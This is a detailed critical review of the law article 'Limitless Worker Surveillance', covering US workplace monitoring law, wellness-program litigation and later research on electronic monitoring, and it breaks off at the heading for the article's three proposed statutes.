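# "Limitless Worker Surveillance" by Ifeoma Ajunwa, Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz

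## Worker monitoring and the US law that allowed it, up to 2017

Worker surveillance is any monitoring of workers by an employer, whether by a supervisor with a stopwatch or a program that records keystrokes. In one much-discussed case, journalists at the *Daily Telegraph* in London found small black boxes labelled "OccupEye" under their desks on Monday 11 January 2016. The boxes sensed heat and motion to detect whether anyone was sitting there. Managers said they wanted to make the office more energy efficient. Staff complained to human resources and to the National Union of Journalists, and by that evening management had withdrawn the sensors and dropped a planned four-week trial (Dearden, 2016, *The Telegraph backtracks on sensors monitoring whether journalists are sitting at desks*). The manufacturer maintained that its system measured the presence of people in a space and did not track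 individuals. It added that the newspaper had written a notice explaining this to staff but never sent it. Fortune (2017) later reported the same boxes at Barclays in London and similar sensors at Lloyds Banking Group.

*Limitless Worker Surveillance* (Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz, 2017), an article in the *California Law Review*, begins with the *Telegraph* because nobody suggested during the uproar that the newspaper had broken the law. This is a slightly odd way to begin an article about American law, since Britain was then subject to European data protection rules. At the time, Ifeoma Ajunwa was an assistant professor at Cornell's school of industrial and labor relations, Kate Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft Research, and Jason Schultz was a professor of clinical law at New York University.

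"Limitless Worker Surveillance" argues that cost and technology used to limit how closely employers could watch their workers, and that American law puts almost nothing in place of those limits now that they have mostly gone. It takes as a premise that workers should not be able to trade their privacy for a job. It treats privacy as a civil rights matter, partly because an employer who learns of a worker's religion or illness can then discriminate on that basis. The law professor Matt Bodie, reviewing the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, noted that it spends little time on why surveillance is bad in itself. The article focuses on the law and on three possible federal statutes that might fix it.

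Most American jobs are "at-will", which means that either side may end the job at any time without giving a cause. This lets an employer set nearly any condition on the job, including that the worker accept monitoring. Much of privacy law relies on notice and consent, so collecting data is lawful once the collector has told a person about it and the person has agreed. In an at-will job, then, a worker's signature on a policy makes the monitoring lawful, and a worker who refuses to sign may lose the job. Ajunwa and colleagues call consent rules "risible" as protection in such a setting, and much of their statutory analysis applies this point to different laws.

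### How monitoring became cheap

Employers monitored their workers, on and off the job, long before computers. In 1855, after consulting six Midwestern railroads and others, Allan Pinkerton founded the detective agency that later took his name. Its agents infiltrated unions, enforced company rules and watched workers whom employers considered a threat. Congress responded with the Anti-Pinkerton Act of 1893, which limited the federal government's power to hire such agencies but did not restrict private employers. Early in the twentieth century, Henry Ford timed his workers' motions with a stopwatch, and detectives from Ford's Sociological Department went to workers' homes to question them about their private lives. Ford's monitoring was limited because a person had to make every observation.

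By the 1980s computers had begun to remove that constraint. In 1987 the Office of Technology Assessment, then Congress's advisory body on technology, published *The Electronic Supervisor*. According to Ajunwa and colleagues, the report found that no law required monitoring to be fair and that unions could offer only limited help. Fewer than 20 percent of office workers belonged to one, and union contracts often let management choose the technology and measure productivity. The article adds that membership had since fallen "even further", to 11.1 percent. Union membership did decline over those decades, but these two figures don't show it, because the first covers only office workers and the second covers all workers.

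The article's most striking case is the delivery company UPS, which in 2009 fitted its trucks with about 200 sensors each. The sensors recorded everything from driving speeds to the length of stops, so managers could see who took unauthorized breaks and work out how many more deliveries would fit into a day. Within four years UPS was handling 1.4 million more packages a day with 1,000 fewer drivers. Because 2009 was a recession year, some of the extra volume would probably have come without the sensors, but a recovery does not explain the smaller number of drivers.

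UPS also credited the sensors with raising seat-belt use to 98.8 percent. One driver said a new colleague kept up his pace by buckling the belt behind him, so that the sensor registered it as fastened, and driving without it. The sociologist Karen Levy found similar pressure among long-distance truckers. Their employers could track their location even when they were off duty, and some of the systems used to contact them could not be muted while they slept.

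To show how common monitoring had become, "Limitless Worker Surveillance" cites an American Management Association survey in which 66 percent of US companies monitored internet use, 45 percent logged keystrokes and 43 percent tracked e-mail. The article takes these figures from a July 2015 magazine piece and doesn't date them, but they are from 2007, about a decade before it appeared. According to the American Management Association, 304 companies took part, about half of them with 500 workers or fewer, and 3 percent used GPS to monitor cell phones. beSpacific's *2007 Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance Survey* (2008) carried the announcement on 28 February 2008.

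Newer figures would presumably have been higher, so the survey's age barely weakens the argument. Ajunwa and colleagues also worry that many workers do not know how far their employers track them, because only Delaware and Connecticut then required employers to tell them (other states have legislated since). Yet in the same survey, 83 percent of employers said that they told workers about keystroke monitoring, and 71 percent said the same about e-mail. These are employers' own reports, and the association's chief executive conceded that workers too often don't read the policies. Still, the result suggests that the problem with notice is less that employers withhold it than that workers can't do anything with it, which fits the article's thesis better than the worry about ignorance does.

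### The federal statutes

The first part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, known as the Wiretap Act, forbids intercepting a communication in transit unless one of the parties consents. Employers can easily carry out ordinary monitoring without violating it. Reading stored copies of e-mails and messages does not count as interception, and a signed policy can supply the consent needed for live monitoring. In *United States v. Ropp* (2004), a federal court in California also held that the Act did not cover a keystroke logger that captured signals between a keyboard and its own computer.

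The article is a little too pessimistic about consent here, because courts have sometimes interpreted consent narrowly. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), a federal appeals court held that a saleswoman who knew her employer monitored sales calls had not, by knowing this, agreed to let it listen to a personal call.

The Stored Communications Act, the second part of the 1986 law, forbids anyone to obtain stored messages by accessing, without authorization, "a facility through which an electronic communication service is provided". Ajunwa and colleagues take "facility" to mean a physical place, and conclude that the Act is of little use now that messages are stored in the cloud and nobody has to enter a building to read them.

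That reading is wrong. The provision does not contain the word "physical", and courts routinely treat an email provider's servers as the facility and a remote login as access. In *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), for example, a federal court in New York found that an employer had violated the Act by logging into a former employee's personal Hotmail and Gmail accounts.

Most claims over work e-mail fail because of an exception that the article does not discuss. The Act permits access authorized by the service provider, and an employer that runs its own mail system is the provider. A federal appeals court applied the exception this way in *Fraser v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance* (2003), where the company had searched an insurance agent's e-mail on its own system. The article is therefore roughly right about office accounts, but for the wrong reason. Its reading of the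 Act also wrongly implies that a worker's private Gmail is just as exposed.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Employers usually own the computers on their workers' desks, so they don't need anyone's permission to search them. According to the article, the law also applies only where the conduct causes at least $5,000 in losses, which a worker would struggle to show if the boss had only read some files. The Supreme Court later narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that "exceeds authorized access" covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them but excludes those who only misuse access they already have.

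"Limitless Worker Surveillance" then considers how courts might apply the discrimination statutes to monitoring, rather than what they have already held. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer might watch who prays at break time or who avoids pork. If a worker has chosen not to disclose a religion, the authors argue, this information is useful only for discriminating, so a court could treat the watching itself as unlawful. They extend the argument to the statutes on disability, pregnancy and age. A Facebook profile, for example, often reveals a worker's age through a birth date or graduation year.

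The argument is attractive, but Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz cite no court that has accepted it. It would also reach only monitoring aimed at a protected trait, not a keystroke logger that records everyone alike. They judge these laws inadequate because Congress wrote them to address discrimination and because federal law does not recognize a loss of privacy as a harm in its own right.

The law is firmer on disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers to ask employees disability-related questions or require medical examinations unless these are job-related and consistent with business necessity. This limits the collection of information, whether or not any discrimination follows. "Limitless Worker Surveillance" mentions the rule only later, in discussing wellness programs. Its section on the Act instead describes how the Secret Service kept photographers from showing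 Franklin Roosevelt's disability.

The survey also covers the Employment Non-Discrimination Act, a bill on sexual orientation and gender identity that Congress never passed. The Supreme Court provided much of the protection the bill would have in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), holding that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender violates Title VII.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 comes closest to a true privacy rule, since it bars employers, with some exceptions, from requesting or requiring genetic information at all. The best-known case under it began when someone kept leaving feces around a workplace in Georgia. The employer had workers give DNA samples, on pain of dismissal according to their complaint, and tested the samples to find the culprit. Two of the workers sued and won $2.25 million in the first case under the Act to reach trial.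 (The article elsewhere gives the sum as $2.2 million.)

Ajunwa and colleagues remark that the facts did not squarely fit an anti-discrimination law, because the employer was trying to identify a person, not learn anyone's risk of disease. The case is useful to them because the workers won without showing that the employer had treated anyone worse for a genetic trait. But the Act is narrow, and workers must go through the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, before suing.

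The last federal law on the list is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996. Its privacy rule binds health plans, claims clearinghouses and most health care providers. It does not cover employers acting only as employers, which is one reason for the legal gaps around wellness programs. Even where the rule applies, individuals cannot sue under HIPAA.

Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz infer from *Acosta v. Byrum* (2006) that employees could use HIPAA against surveillance meant to discover a genetic condition. In that case, a patient alleged that her psychiatrist had let an office manager use his access code, and that the manager had then read her records and disclosed them to others. A North Carolina appeals court allowed her to cite HIPAA as the standard of care in an ordinary negligence suit. The inference goes well beyond the case, because the defendant was a doctor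 responsible for a patient's records, and most employers have no such relationship with their staff.

### Two statutes the article leaves out

Ajunwa and colleagues write that "there are no federal laws that expressly address employer surveillance", which is hard to reconcile with the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. The Act protects workers who act together over pay and conditions, with or without a union, and forbids employers to interfere with them. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, has long treated spying on union activity, or giving workers the impression that management is doing so, as unlawful interference. In *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), the Board also held that an employer with a unionized workforce must bargain over hidden cameras before installing them.

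"Limitless Worker Surveillance" mentions neither the National Labor Relations Act nor the National Labor Relations Board, a strange omission given that its history begins with Pinkerton agents infiltrating unions. Bodie's review in Jotwell does mention the Act, and fairly says that it addresses surveillance "only in limited circumstances". The Act does little for a worker whose employer measures her typing speed. It excludes supervisors and independent contractors, and it requires employers to bargain over cameras only where workers have a union.

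The other omission is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from requiring or requesting lie detector tests, with exceptions for security firms, some drug companies and certain theft investigations. The act is relevant even if a lie detector test is not considered surveillance, because the article's own figure of what employers monitor includes psychometric testing, drug testing and biometrics.

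Workers also cannot waive the 1988 Act's protection, except in a written settlement of a pending claim. By 2017, this federal law had banned one intrusive method of inspecting workers for almost thirty years, and employers could not avoid the ban by giving notice and getting consent. "Limitless Worker Surveillance" proposes that Congress pass a broader non-waivable statute, also abbreviated EPPA, and the 1988 Act would have been the best precedent for it.

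Their sentence about federal law is therefore false as written, but it was close to true for the monitoring most workers faced, such as cameras over work areas, GPS in company vehicles and logs of computer use. Congress had banned a few specific intrusions and left routine monitoring to employers and the states.

### California, Massachusetts and the smokers

In most states, the starting point was judge-made law. Courts generally let employers watch the work areas they own and control, Bodie explains, and employers ran into legal trouble mainly when they secretly recorded people in places such as bathrooms. Government workers can also invoke the Constitution, but "Limitless Worker Surveillance" contradicts itself on how much privacy this gives them. It says first that they have no reasonable expectation of privacy at work, and nine pages later that they have far greater privacy rights than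 private employees. The later statement is more accurate. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), which the article cites for part of the first statement, the justices accepted that a doctor at a state hospital had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his desk and file cabinets.

State statutes added rules that varied from state to state. Before 2012, those on workplace cameras were fairly modest. Some restricted sound recording but not silent video, some banned cameras in restrooms and changing rooms, and some only required notice. In 2012 Maryland became the first state to stop employers from demanding the passwords to workers' personal accounts, and at least a dozen others had followed by 2015.

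California is the article's example of strong protection. Its constitution protects privacy, and its criminal law makes it a misdemeanor to track a person's location with an electronic device without consent. In *Mintz v. Mark Bartelstein & Associates* (2012), a federal court there found that a former employer had intruded on a protected interest by using a man's Gmail account to learn the terms of his new job. But the tracking law allows tracking with consent, so at-will workers in California face the same problem as under federal law.

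"Limitless Worker Surveillance" uses Massachusetts as its example of weak protection, relying mostly on one case. Scott Rodrigues took a job as a truck driver on condition that he pass a drug screen that included nicotine. Two weeks after he started work, the result came back positive and the company fired him. He sued under the state's privacy statute, among other laws, and lost. Ajunwa and colleagues conclude that Massachusetts courts have not found a privacy interest in what employees do outside the workplace.

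The ruling will not bear that much weight. It came from a federal trial judge applying state law, O'Toole (2009), in *Rodrigues v. EG Systems, Inc*. Keating, Jaffe and Gannon, in *Court Extinguishes Smoker's Claims*, an account by lawyers who welcomed the result as a victory for employers, describe the grounds as narrow. Massachusetts courts normally weigh the employer's business interest against the worker's privacy, and this court never got that far. Rodrigues had smoked in public, bought cigarettes openly and left a pack on his dashboard, where a supervisor saw it, so the judge found that he had kept nothing private. Keating and colleagues thought it unclear whether the result would hold for someone who gave the employer no sign of smoking. (The article also identifies Scotts, whose supervisor saw the pack, as "another employer". EG Systems did business as Scotts LawnService, so they were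 the same company.)

Another part of the ruling supports the article's thesis better. Massachusetts civil rights law forbids interfering with a person's rights by threats, intimidation or coercion. The court held that threatening to fire an at-will employee who refuses a nicotine test does not count as a threat under that law.

After Rodrigues, "Limitless Worker Surveillance" presents a table of all the states, using the treatment of smokers as a "litmus test" for worker privacy. The table lists nine states where an employer could fire a worker for smoking off duty: Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Georgia, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Texas, Virginia and Washington. It draws on the legal publisher Nolo, and the count looks far too low. *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* (Patel and Schmidt, 2017) reviewed every state's statutes as of January 2015 and found 21 states with no protection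 for tobacco users. Arizona, Ohio and Pennsylvania are among those 21, but the table in "Limitless Worker Surveillance" lists them as states where a worker could not be fired for smoking.

Rodrigues's employer, Scotts, had given nearly the same number years earlier, when it refused to hire smokers "in the 20 states that allow it", according to Insurance Journal's *Mass. employee smoking over firing* (2006). The American Lung Association, which opposes laws protecting smokers, still counted 29 states and the District of Columbia with such protections in May 2026. The mistake weakens the paper's argument, which a higher number would have supported more strongly.

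Even a correct count of smoking laws might not measure privacy at all. Bodie pointed out in Jotwell that these laws often owed more to lobbying by the tobacco industry than to concern for workers' rights, and the evidence supports him. Patel and Schmidt found that the cigarette maker Philip Morris gave the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) $75,000 a year for three years from 1988 to support its work on civil liberties in the workplace. The sponsor of New Hampshire's law said that a Philip Morris lobbyist had brought the bill forward. Kentucky and North Carolina, both leading tobacco growers, have laws protecting smokers.

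Patel and Schmidt also found a privacy rationale in the laws of 24 states, and lobbying for a law does not settle what it protects. Nolo's *Workplace Smoking Laws* separates statutes written for smokers from general ones that cover any lawful conduct away from work. The general statutes more plausibly suggest that a legislature cared about private life. North Dakota's, for instance, covers lawful activity off the employer's premises during nonworking hours, unless that activity conflicts directly with the employer's essential business interests.

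The litmus test also conflicts with the article's other evidence. Alaska, Florida and Washington are among the nine states where a worker could lose a job for smoking, but also among the ten whose constitutions, according to the article, protect the privacy of public employees. Washington had passed a password law too. The mismatch is not very surprising, because a smokers' rights law generally restricts what an employer may do with a fact about a worker but doesn't stop the employer from looking for it.

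## Wellness programs, wearables and productivity apps

Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz believe that the nature of monitoring has changed, as well as its price. Employers used to monitor workers themselves, but now they increasingly ask workers to help by wearing a tracker or logging their own progress. Ajunwa and colleagues call this surveillance "ostensibly participatory" because an employer can present a program as a benefit and still put workers who refuse at a disadvantage.

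"Limitless Worker Surveillance" illustrates the change in worker surveillance with workplace wellness programs and productivity apps. Workers agree to both, which is most of what a notice-and-consent rule requires. Both also extend past the working day, since a wellness program collects facts about the worker's body and a phone app goes home with the worker.

"Limitless Worker Surveillance" claims that workplace surveillance has "mostly moved away" from the older, authoritarian kind, but its evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. It offers no measure of the shift, and the OccupEye boxes, UPS sensors and keystroke loggers all work without the worker's participation. It would be easier to defend the claim that participatory surveillance has grown alongside the older kind without replacing it.

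### Where wellness data go, and what refusing costs

According to the article, 99 percent of firms with 200 or more workers offered at least one wellness program by 2013. That figure includes gym discounts, which may require little personal data. The programs more relevant to surveillance ask workers to take medical tests, fill out health questionnaires or share readings from a tracker such as a Fitbit.

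The data usually pass through several companies. Montgomery (2014) described one such chain in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Honeywell International Inc*. Honeywell's workers gave a blood sample and had their weight and waist measured, either by the laboratory company Quest Diagnostics or by their own doctors. Quest sent its results to an outside health management company and a research center at the University of Michigan. Honeywell received only aggregate figures. With a wearable, the readings typically go first to the tracker's manufacturer and then to the wellness vendor.

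Ajunwa and colleagues object that vendors hide the data and formulas they use to decide who is healthy. They also doubt the readings from wearable trackers. A wrist tracker measures motion, not exertion, so it can miss a bicycle ride.

Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz also claim that an employer who provides a tracker owns it, and may therefore look at its data at any time without permission. Their footnote for this claim quotes a sociologist talking about company laptops. An employer can open a laptop and read the files on it, but a tracker's readings are mostly stored on someone else's servers, where access depends on contracts and sometimes on health privacy law. The article names no employer that had read an individual worker's wellness records. Aggregate data carries some risk too, since in a small office it may be easy to guess whose blood pressure raised the average.

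Employers use financial incentives to get workers to hand over the data. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 let them tie up to 30 percent of the cost of insurance coverage to meeting a health standard, such as a target weight, and up to 50 percent where the aim was to stop smoking. The average premium for one worker was $6,251 in 2015, according to the health research organization KFF, so those limits came to about $1,875 and $3,125. The average incentive that year was $693 per employee, up from $430 five years earlier. This was roughly 11 percent of the premium, well below both limits.

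Whether such a sum is a reward or a penalty depends on what the worker would have paid if the program did not exist. In 2014 Honeywell put money into the health savings accounts (HSAs) of some workers who took the tests, and those who declined simply went without it. For 2015 the company added a $500 surcharge for workers who refused, or $41.67 a month out of their pay. It also presumed that anyone who refused was a tobacco user, which cost another $1,000. Montgomery's figures give these totals for a worker earning under $100,000, the limit for the HSA money:

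| Cost of refusing the 2015 tests | Single worker, smallest HSA payment | Worker and spouse, largest HSA payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HSA money lost | $250 | $1,500 |
| Surcharge for refusing | $500 | $500 |
| Tobacco surcharge | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | $1,750 | $4,000 |

The HSA money is a forgone reward. The rest is a penalty in the ordinary sense, because it leaves the worker worse off than if Honeywell had never started the program. A nonsmoker could avoid the tobacco surcharge by other means, such as a doctor's report, which would cut the first total to $750. Under the Affordable Care Act, there is no such distinction, because "the absence of a surcharge" counts as a reward. The EEOC had taken the opposite view since 2000, treating a program as voluntary only if the employer "neither requires participation nor penalizes employees who do not participate".

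### The three EEOC suits

This conflict led to three suits in 2014. The Americans with Disabilities Act limits medical examinations but makes an exception for voluntary health programs. It also has an insurance "safe harbor" that lets benefit plans classify and underwrite risks. Employers argued that the safe harbor also covered their wellness programs.

Orion Energy Systems, a company in Wisconsin, paid the whole insurance premium for workers who took part in its wellness program and nothing for those who declined. Wendy Schobert objected to the program, declined to take part and lost her job. In September 2016 a federal judge rejected Orion's safe harbor defense but held that Schobert's choice whether to take part had been voluntary (EEOC, *Wisconsin Court Rejects Employer's Argument That Wellness Programs Are Insulated from Disability Law*, 2016). The judge ruled that a trial should decide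 whether Orion had fired her for objecting.

The parties settled first. In the consent decree (*EEOC v Orion Energy Systems Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, 2017), Orion denied wrongdoing, paid Schobert $100,000 and accepted a 30 percent cap on incentives for three years. The cap was to end early if the EEOC's rules on incentives were no longer in force, which happened about fifteen months before the three years were up.

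Flambeau, a manufacturer, made testing a condition of its contribution to workers' premiums. Dale Arnold missed the deadline in 2012 and lost his coverage. The article's account ends there, but Flambeau restored the insurance retroactively after he took the tests. A trial judge held that the safe harbor protected the program, and in January 2017 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit without deciding that question. Hamilton (2017), in *EEOC v. Flambeau, Incorporated*, explained that there was nothing left to remedy because Arnold had resigned and had never paid the $82.02 in medical bills he claimed, and Flambeau had already dropped mandatory testing because it cost more than it was worth.

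The Honeywell case was the shortest. The EEOC said in its *Petition for a Temporary Restraining Order and Preliminary Injunction* (2014) that the penalties could reach $4,000, the same as the higher total above. Ten days after the EEOC filed, Judge Montgomery refused to block the penalties because Honeywell could refund the money if it lost. She noted "great uncertainty" over how the statutes fit together and never ruled on whether the program was lawful.

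"Limitless Worker Surveillance" omits these outcomes. It describes Orion as pending and does not mention the ruling that participation was voluntary. It quotes two sentences about the EEOC's request in Honeywell, but does not mention that they come from the order denying it. Including the outcomes would have strengthened the article's argument. In Orion, the court called a worker's choice voluntary even though her employer charged her the entire premium for keeping her medical information to herself, which is a very good illustration of weak consent rules.

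### What "voluntary" means now

Ajunwa and colleagues also write that the EEOC had yet to say formally what counts as a penalty, but it had done so in May 2016, in rules that the article cites. Under those rules, an incentive of up to 30 percent of the cost of covering one worker did not make a program involuntary. Orion's program would have failed this test, according to the benefits consultancy Buck (2017), but the rules came too late to apply to it.

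A companion rule under the genetic information law allowed a second 30 percent if a spouse took part. Based on KFF's 2015 average, the difference for a couple could therefore have been about $3,750 a year. AARP, which represents older Americans, sued in October 2016, arguing that sums like these coerced people into disclosing medical information.

In August 2017, AARP won *AARP v. United States Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Judge John Bates held that the EEOC had failed to justify its 30 percent figure, not that the figure was too high. In a passage quoted in Manatt's *Court Finds Wellness Regs Too Sick to Stand*, he wrote that the agency had defined "voluntary" in financial terms, apparently without considering the financial effect on the people concerned. The law firm Constangy thought the EEOC's most important failure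 was that it never weighed the combined pressure of the two incentives. Bates later struck down the incentive rules as of January 1, 2019.

In January 2021 the EEOC proposed limiting most programs that collect health data to a "de minimis" incentive, which JD Supra illustrates with a water bottle or a small gift card. The proposal kept the 30 percent limit for health-plan programs that required workers to achieve a result, such as healthy blood pressure, or do an activity, such as regular walking. An employer could therefore have paid a worker much more for lowering her blood pressure than for having it measured. The Biden administration froze pending regulations on its first day, and the EEOC withdrew the proposal.

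The law firm Epstein Becker Green pointed out at the time that this left employers with no federal figure for how large an incentive can be before a program stops being voluntary under the disability law. No replacement appears to have followed, and workers have had to test the limit case by case. In 2022, Yale University agreed to pay $1.29 million to settle a suit over the $25 a week it charged staff who stayed out of its program. The AARP Foundation has filed a charge with the EEOC over another employer's $1,200 surcharge.

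The EEOC addressed wearables directly in a December 2024 fact sheet. The agency warned that using a device to collect data on a worker's physical condition may amount to a medical examination, and that an employer who inferred a pregnancy from heart rate or temperature and then fired the worker would break the law. The fact sheet's current status is unclear. In 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that the EEOC and three other agencies had withdrawn or were reviewing their guidance on digital surveillance, but the EEOC document it described as taken down was an earlier one on algorithms and disability. The fact sheet never had the force of law, and the limits on medical examinations that it interpreted are still in the statute.

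### Whether the programs improve health

Ajunwa and colleagues hardly discuss whether wellness programs work. Two large randomized trials have since given employers reason to doubt it.

*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2019) reports on a program at the University of Illinois. Nearly 5,000 employees signed up for the study, and a lottery decided which 3,300 could join the program. It offered a health screening, a risk questionnaire and activities such as fitness classes. After more than two years, the program had increased screening, but the researchers found no significant effect on medical spending, productivity, self-reported health or other health behaviors. Their results were precise enough to rule out 84 percent of earlier estimates of the effect on spending and absence.

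The trial also showed why the earlier estimates were so favorable. Employees who chose to participate had lower medical costs and healthier habits before the program began, so a simple comparison with everyone else would have mistaken those existing differences for effects of the program. The researchers also varied the payment for screening. About 47 percent took part when offered nothing, 59 percent when offered $100 and 63 percent when offered $200. Clearly, some people who would otherwise decline will take part if they are paid, though the rates would probably be lower in an ordinary workforce because everyone in the study had volunteered for it.

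*Effect of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health and Economic Outcomes* (Song and Baicker, 2019) reports a randomized trial at BJ's Wholesale Club, an American chain of warehouse stores. The trial covered 160 sites with about 33,000 workers, and 20 of the sites were randomly assigned an 18-month program on subjects such as nutrition, exercise and stress. Workers at those sites were more likely than workers at the control sites to say that they exercised regularly (69.8 percent against 61.9) and that they were managing their weight (69.2 percent against 54.7). There was no significant difference in clinical measures such as blood pressure and cholesterol, in health spending, or in absence and job performance. A three-year follow-up had similar results.

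Neither trial rules out benefits that take longer to appear, and neither tested penalties as heavy as Honeywell's. But the results match the experience of Flambeau, which, according to Hamilton, gave up mandatory testing partly because workers were not using their results to change how they lived. The loss of privacy is harder to defend if the main effect of these programs is that workers get screened.

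### Xora and BetterWorks

The article's main example of a productivity app is Xora, which recorded the location of workers' phones. Myrna Arias, a sales executive in California for the money transfer company Intermex, said that her employer made her install it on a company iPhone. She accepted tracking during working hours but objected to it at other times, comparing the app to a prisoner's ankle monitor. According to her complaint, her boss admitted that the app followed her off duty and said he knew how fast she had been driving. She deleted it, and Intermex fired her in 2014. (The article gives 2015, the year she sued.)

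The two sides settled, so no court decided whether Arias's account was true or whether such tracking was legal. Ajunwa and colleagues first present her account as allegations but later write that the case "demonstrates" that apps may be switched on without a worker's knowledge. It doesn't demonstrate this, because Arias knew about the tracking and deleted the app for that reason. The article is also inconsistent about what she had turned off, saying in one place that it was the app and in another that it was the phone.

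Xora is a weak example of participatory surveillance, since Arias's only part in it was to carry the phone. BetterWorks, a program for setting and tracking goals at work, is a much better example. Workers recorded their progress toward a measurable goal on a dashboard that everyone in the company could see. A picture of a tree represented each worker's progress, growing with accomplishments and shriveling with poor productivity. Colleagues could then encourage or shame each other without a manager's involvement.

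Ajunwa and colleagues see this as a break with Frederick Winslow Taylor's scientific management, which divided a job into small tasks and studied how to do each one efficiently. The newer software focuses on the worker and is meant to get workers to discipline themselves. The design of BetterWorks supports this reading, but the article reports nothing from people who used it, so its claim about shaming remains a plausible guess.

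### Stress, injuries and bad measurements

Ajunwa and colleagues warned that constant monitoring causes stress and pushes workers into injuring themselves. Later research supports the warning about stress, though the average effect is small. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples totalling more than 23,000 people. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.11 with stress, so it accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation between people. Its correlation with performance was −0.01, which is practically zero. Workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Another meta-analysis, *The Impact of Electronic Monitoring on Employees' Job Satisfaction, Stress, Performance, and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), reached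 almost identical figures for stress and performance and found slightly lower job satisfaction among monitored workers.

The figure for performance weakens employers' case more than the figure for stress does. "Limitless Worker Surveillance" mostly accepts that monitoring makes workers more productive and argues that privacy matters more. If the average gain is close to zero, employers have much less benefit to weigh against privacy. Individual results can differ widely from the average, though, so UPS's sensors may have done what the company wanted.

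The evidence on injuries is more mixed. GAO's *Digital Surveillance*, published in September 2025, drew on 122 studies and on interviews with 11 organizations, including union and civil liberties groups and two security industry associations. Thirteen studies found that monitoring can reduce the risk of injury and four found that it increased the risk, with two studies counted in both groups. The thirteen include a paper on antenna design and a pilot study of ballet dancers. Papers like these may show that a sensor can detect a hazard or track fatigue, but that doesn't establish that fewer people got hurt.

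The employer's purpose seems to matter more than the device. Most of the people GAO interviewed thought monitoring for safety could prevent injuries, for example by warning a worker about heat or an abnormal heart rate. Most also said monitoring for speed could cause injuries, for example when a delivery schedule doesn't allow for traffic. GAO cautions that many of the studies relied on workers' self-reports, and that few used clinical measures or followed people over time.

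"Limitless Worker Surveillance" argues that productivity data may be inaccurate because fitness trackers are unreliable. This is a poor argument, since a wristband's failure to record a bicycle ride is not evidence about software that counts completed tasks. GAO's interviews provide better reasons for doubt. Some tools do not record time spent reading, thinking or helping a colleague. Employers may base targets on a sample with too few older or disabled workers, and call-center software can give people lower scores because of their accents.

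For *Workplace monitoring platforms are sharing your data* (2026), researchers at Northeastern University tested nine widely used monitoring platforms. All nine passed identifying details, such as names and e-mail addresses, to other companies, including Facebook, Google and Microsoft. Together, the platforms also sent information about online activity to 145 outside web domains. Only two of the nine companies named any recipients in their public policies, and those lists were incomplete. Managers' data accounted for 76 of the 121 cases of shared personal details.

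Ajunwa and colleagues worried mainly about what the employer would see. They treated outside companies as a danger chiefly in wellness programs, where the vendor holds health data. The Northeastern results suggest that ordinary monitoring software poses the same danger, and that a worker who agrees to her employer's monitoring may also be accepting a good deal of advertising technology. Three of the nine platforms could collect a worker's location while the app ran in the background, potentially after the worker had clocked out. Arias's story is therefore technically unremarkable, although the researchers tested what the software could do, not how often employers used it that way.

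### Monitoring as a pretext

The most serious concern in this part of the article is that employers could use monitoring to disguise discrimination. For example, a manager who wants to fire a pregnant worker might find a dip in her productivity score and give that as the reason. Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz present this as "a worry" about apps and cite no case in which it happened.

Ajunwa, Crawford and Schultz are less careful about wellness programs. The article says that the EEOC brought its three suits on the suspicion that employers were using the programs as "backdoors to employment discrimination". But the suits were about compulsion. The EEOC alleged that the employers had forced workers to undergo medical examinations and that Orion had punished a worker for objecting. None of the suits depended on a claim that an employer had used test results to decide whom to fire. In Honeywell's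 case, the EEOC did not allege a violation of medical privacy.

"Limitless Worker Surveillance" also suggests that obese workers and smokers avoid wellness programs because they fear for their jobs. The Illinois trial found that the employees who joined were healthier, but it can't show whether fear kept others away. Whatever the reason, if healthier workers collect the rewards and less healthy workers pay the surcharges, the program moves money to the healthier workers without anyone looking at an individual's results.

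GAO's evidence likewise concerns unequal effects more than hidden motives. Two of its studies found that some tools could misjudge the performance of Black workers. Another study is closer to the concern raised in the article. It warned that software that reads emotions could flag a woman for disagreeing with her manager and give the employer an excuse to fire her, though this too is a prediction. The lack of proven cases is only weakly reassuring, because workers rarely see the data behind a dismissal, and officials told GAO that the EEOC and the other agencies do not track which complaints involve digital surveillance.

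## The three federal laws considered in 2017 and how scholars responded

In the abstract of a draft posted in March 2016, Ajunwa and colleagues promised "a new comprehensive framework for worker privacy protections" that should withstand future trends. In the version that the *California Law Review* published the next year, they instead weighed three possible federal laws, from the broadest to the narrowest, without offering a single framework. They found a law for the employment relationship alone "more promising" than one covering everybody's data. They had also grown less sure of law as a way to limit surveillance. In the draft's abstract, they called it "the last meaningful avenue", but in the published abstract they asked whether it was still a meaningful avenue.

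The old abstract is still on the paper's page at SSRN, a repository for social science research, which has recorded 57,274 abstract views and 7,846 downloads. The law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl chose the paper for a reading list published by the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, and the Institute repeats the promise of a comprehensive framework there. Some readers may therefore know the article for a proposal it doesn't make.

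### The three proposals

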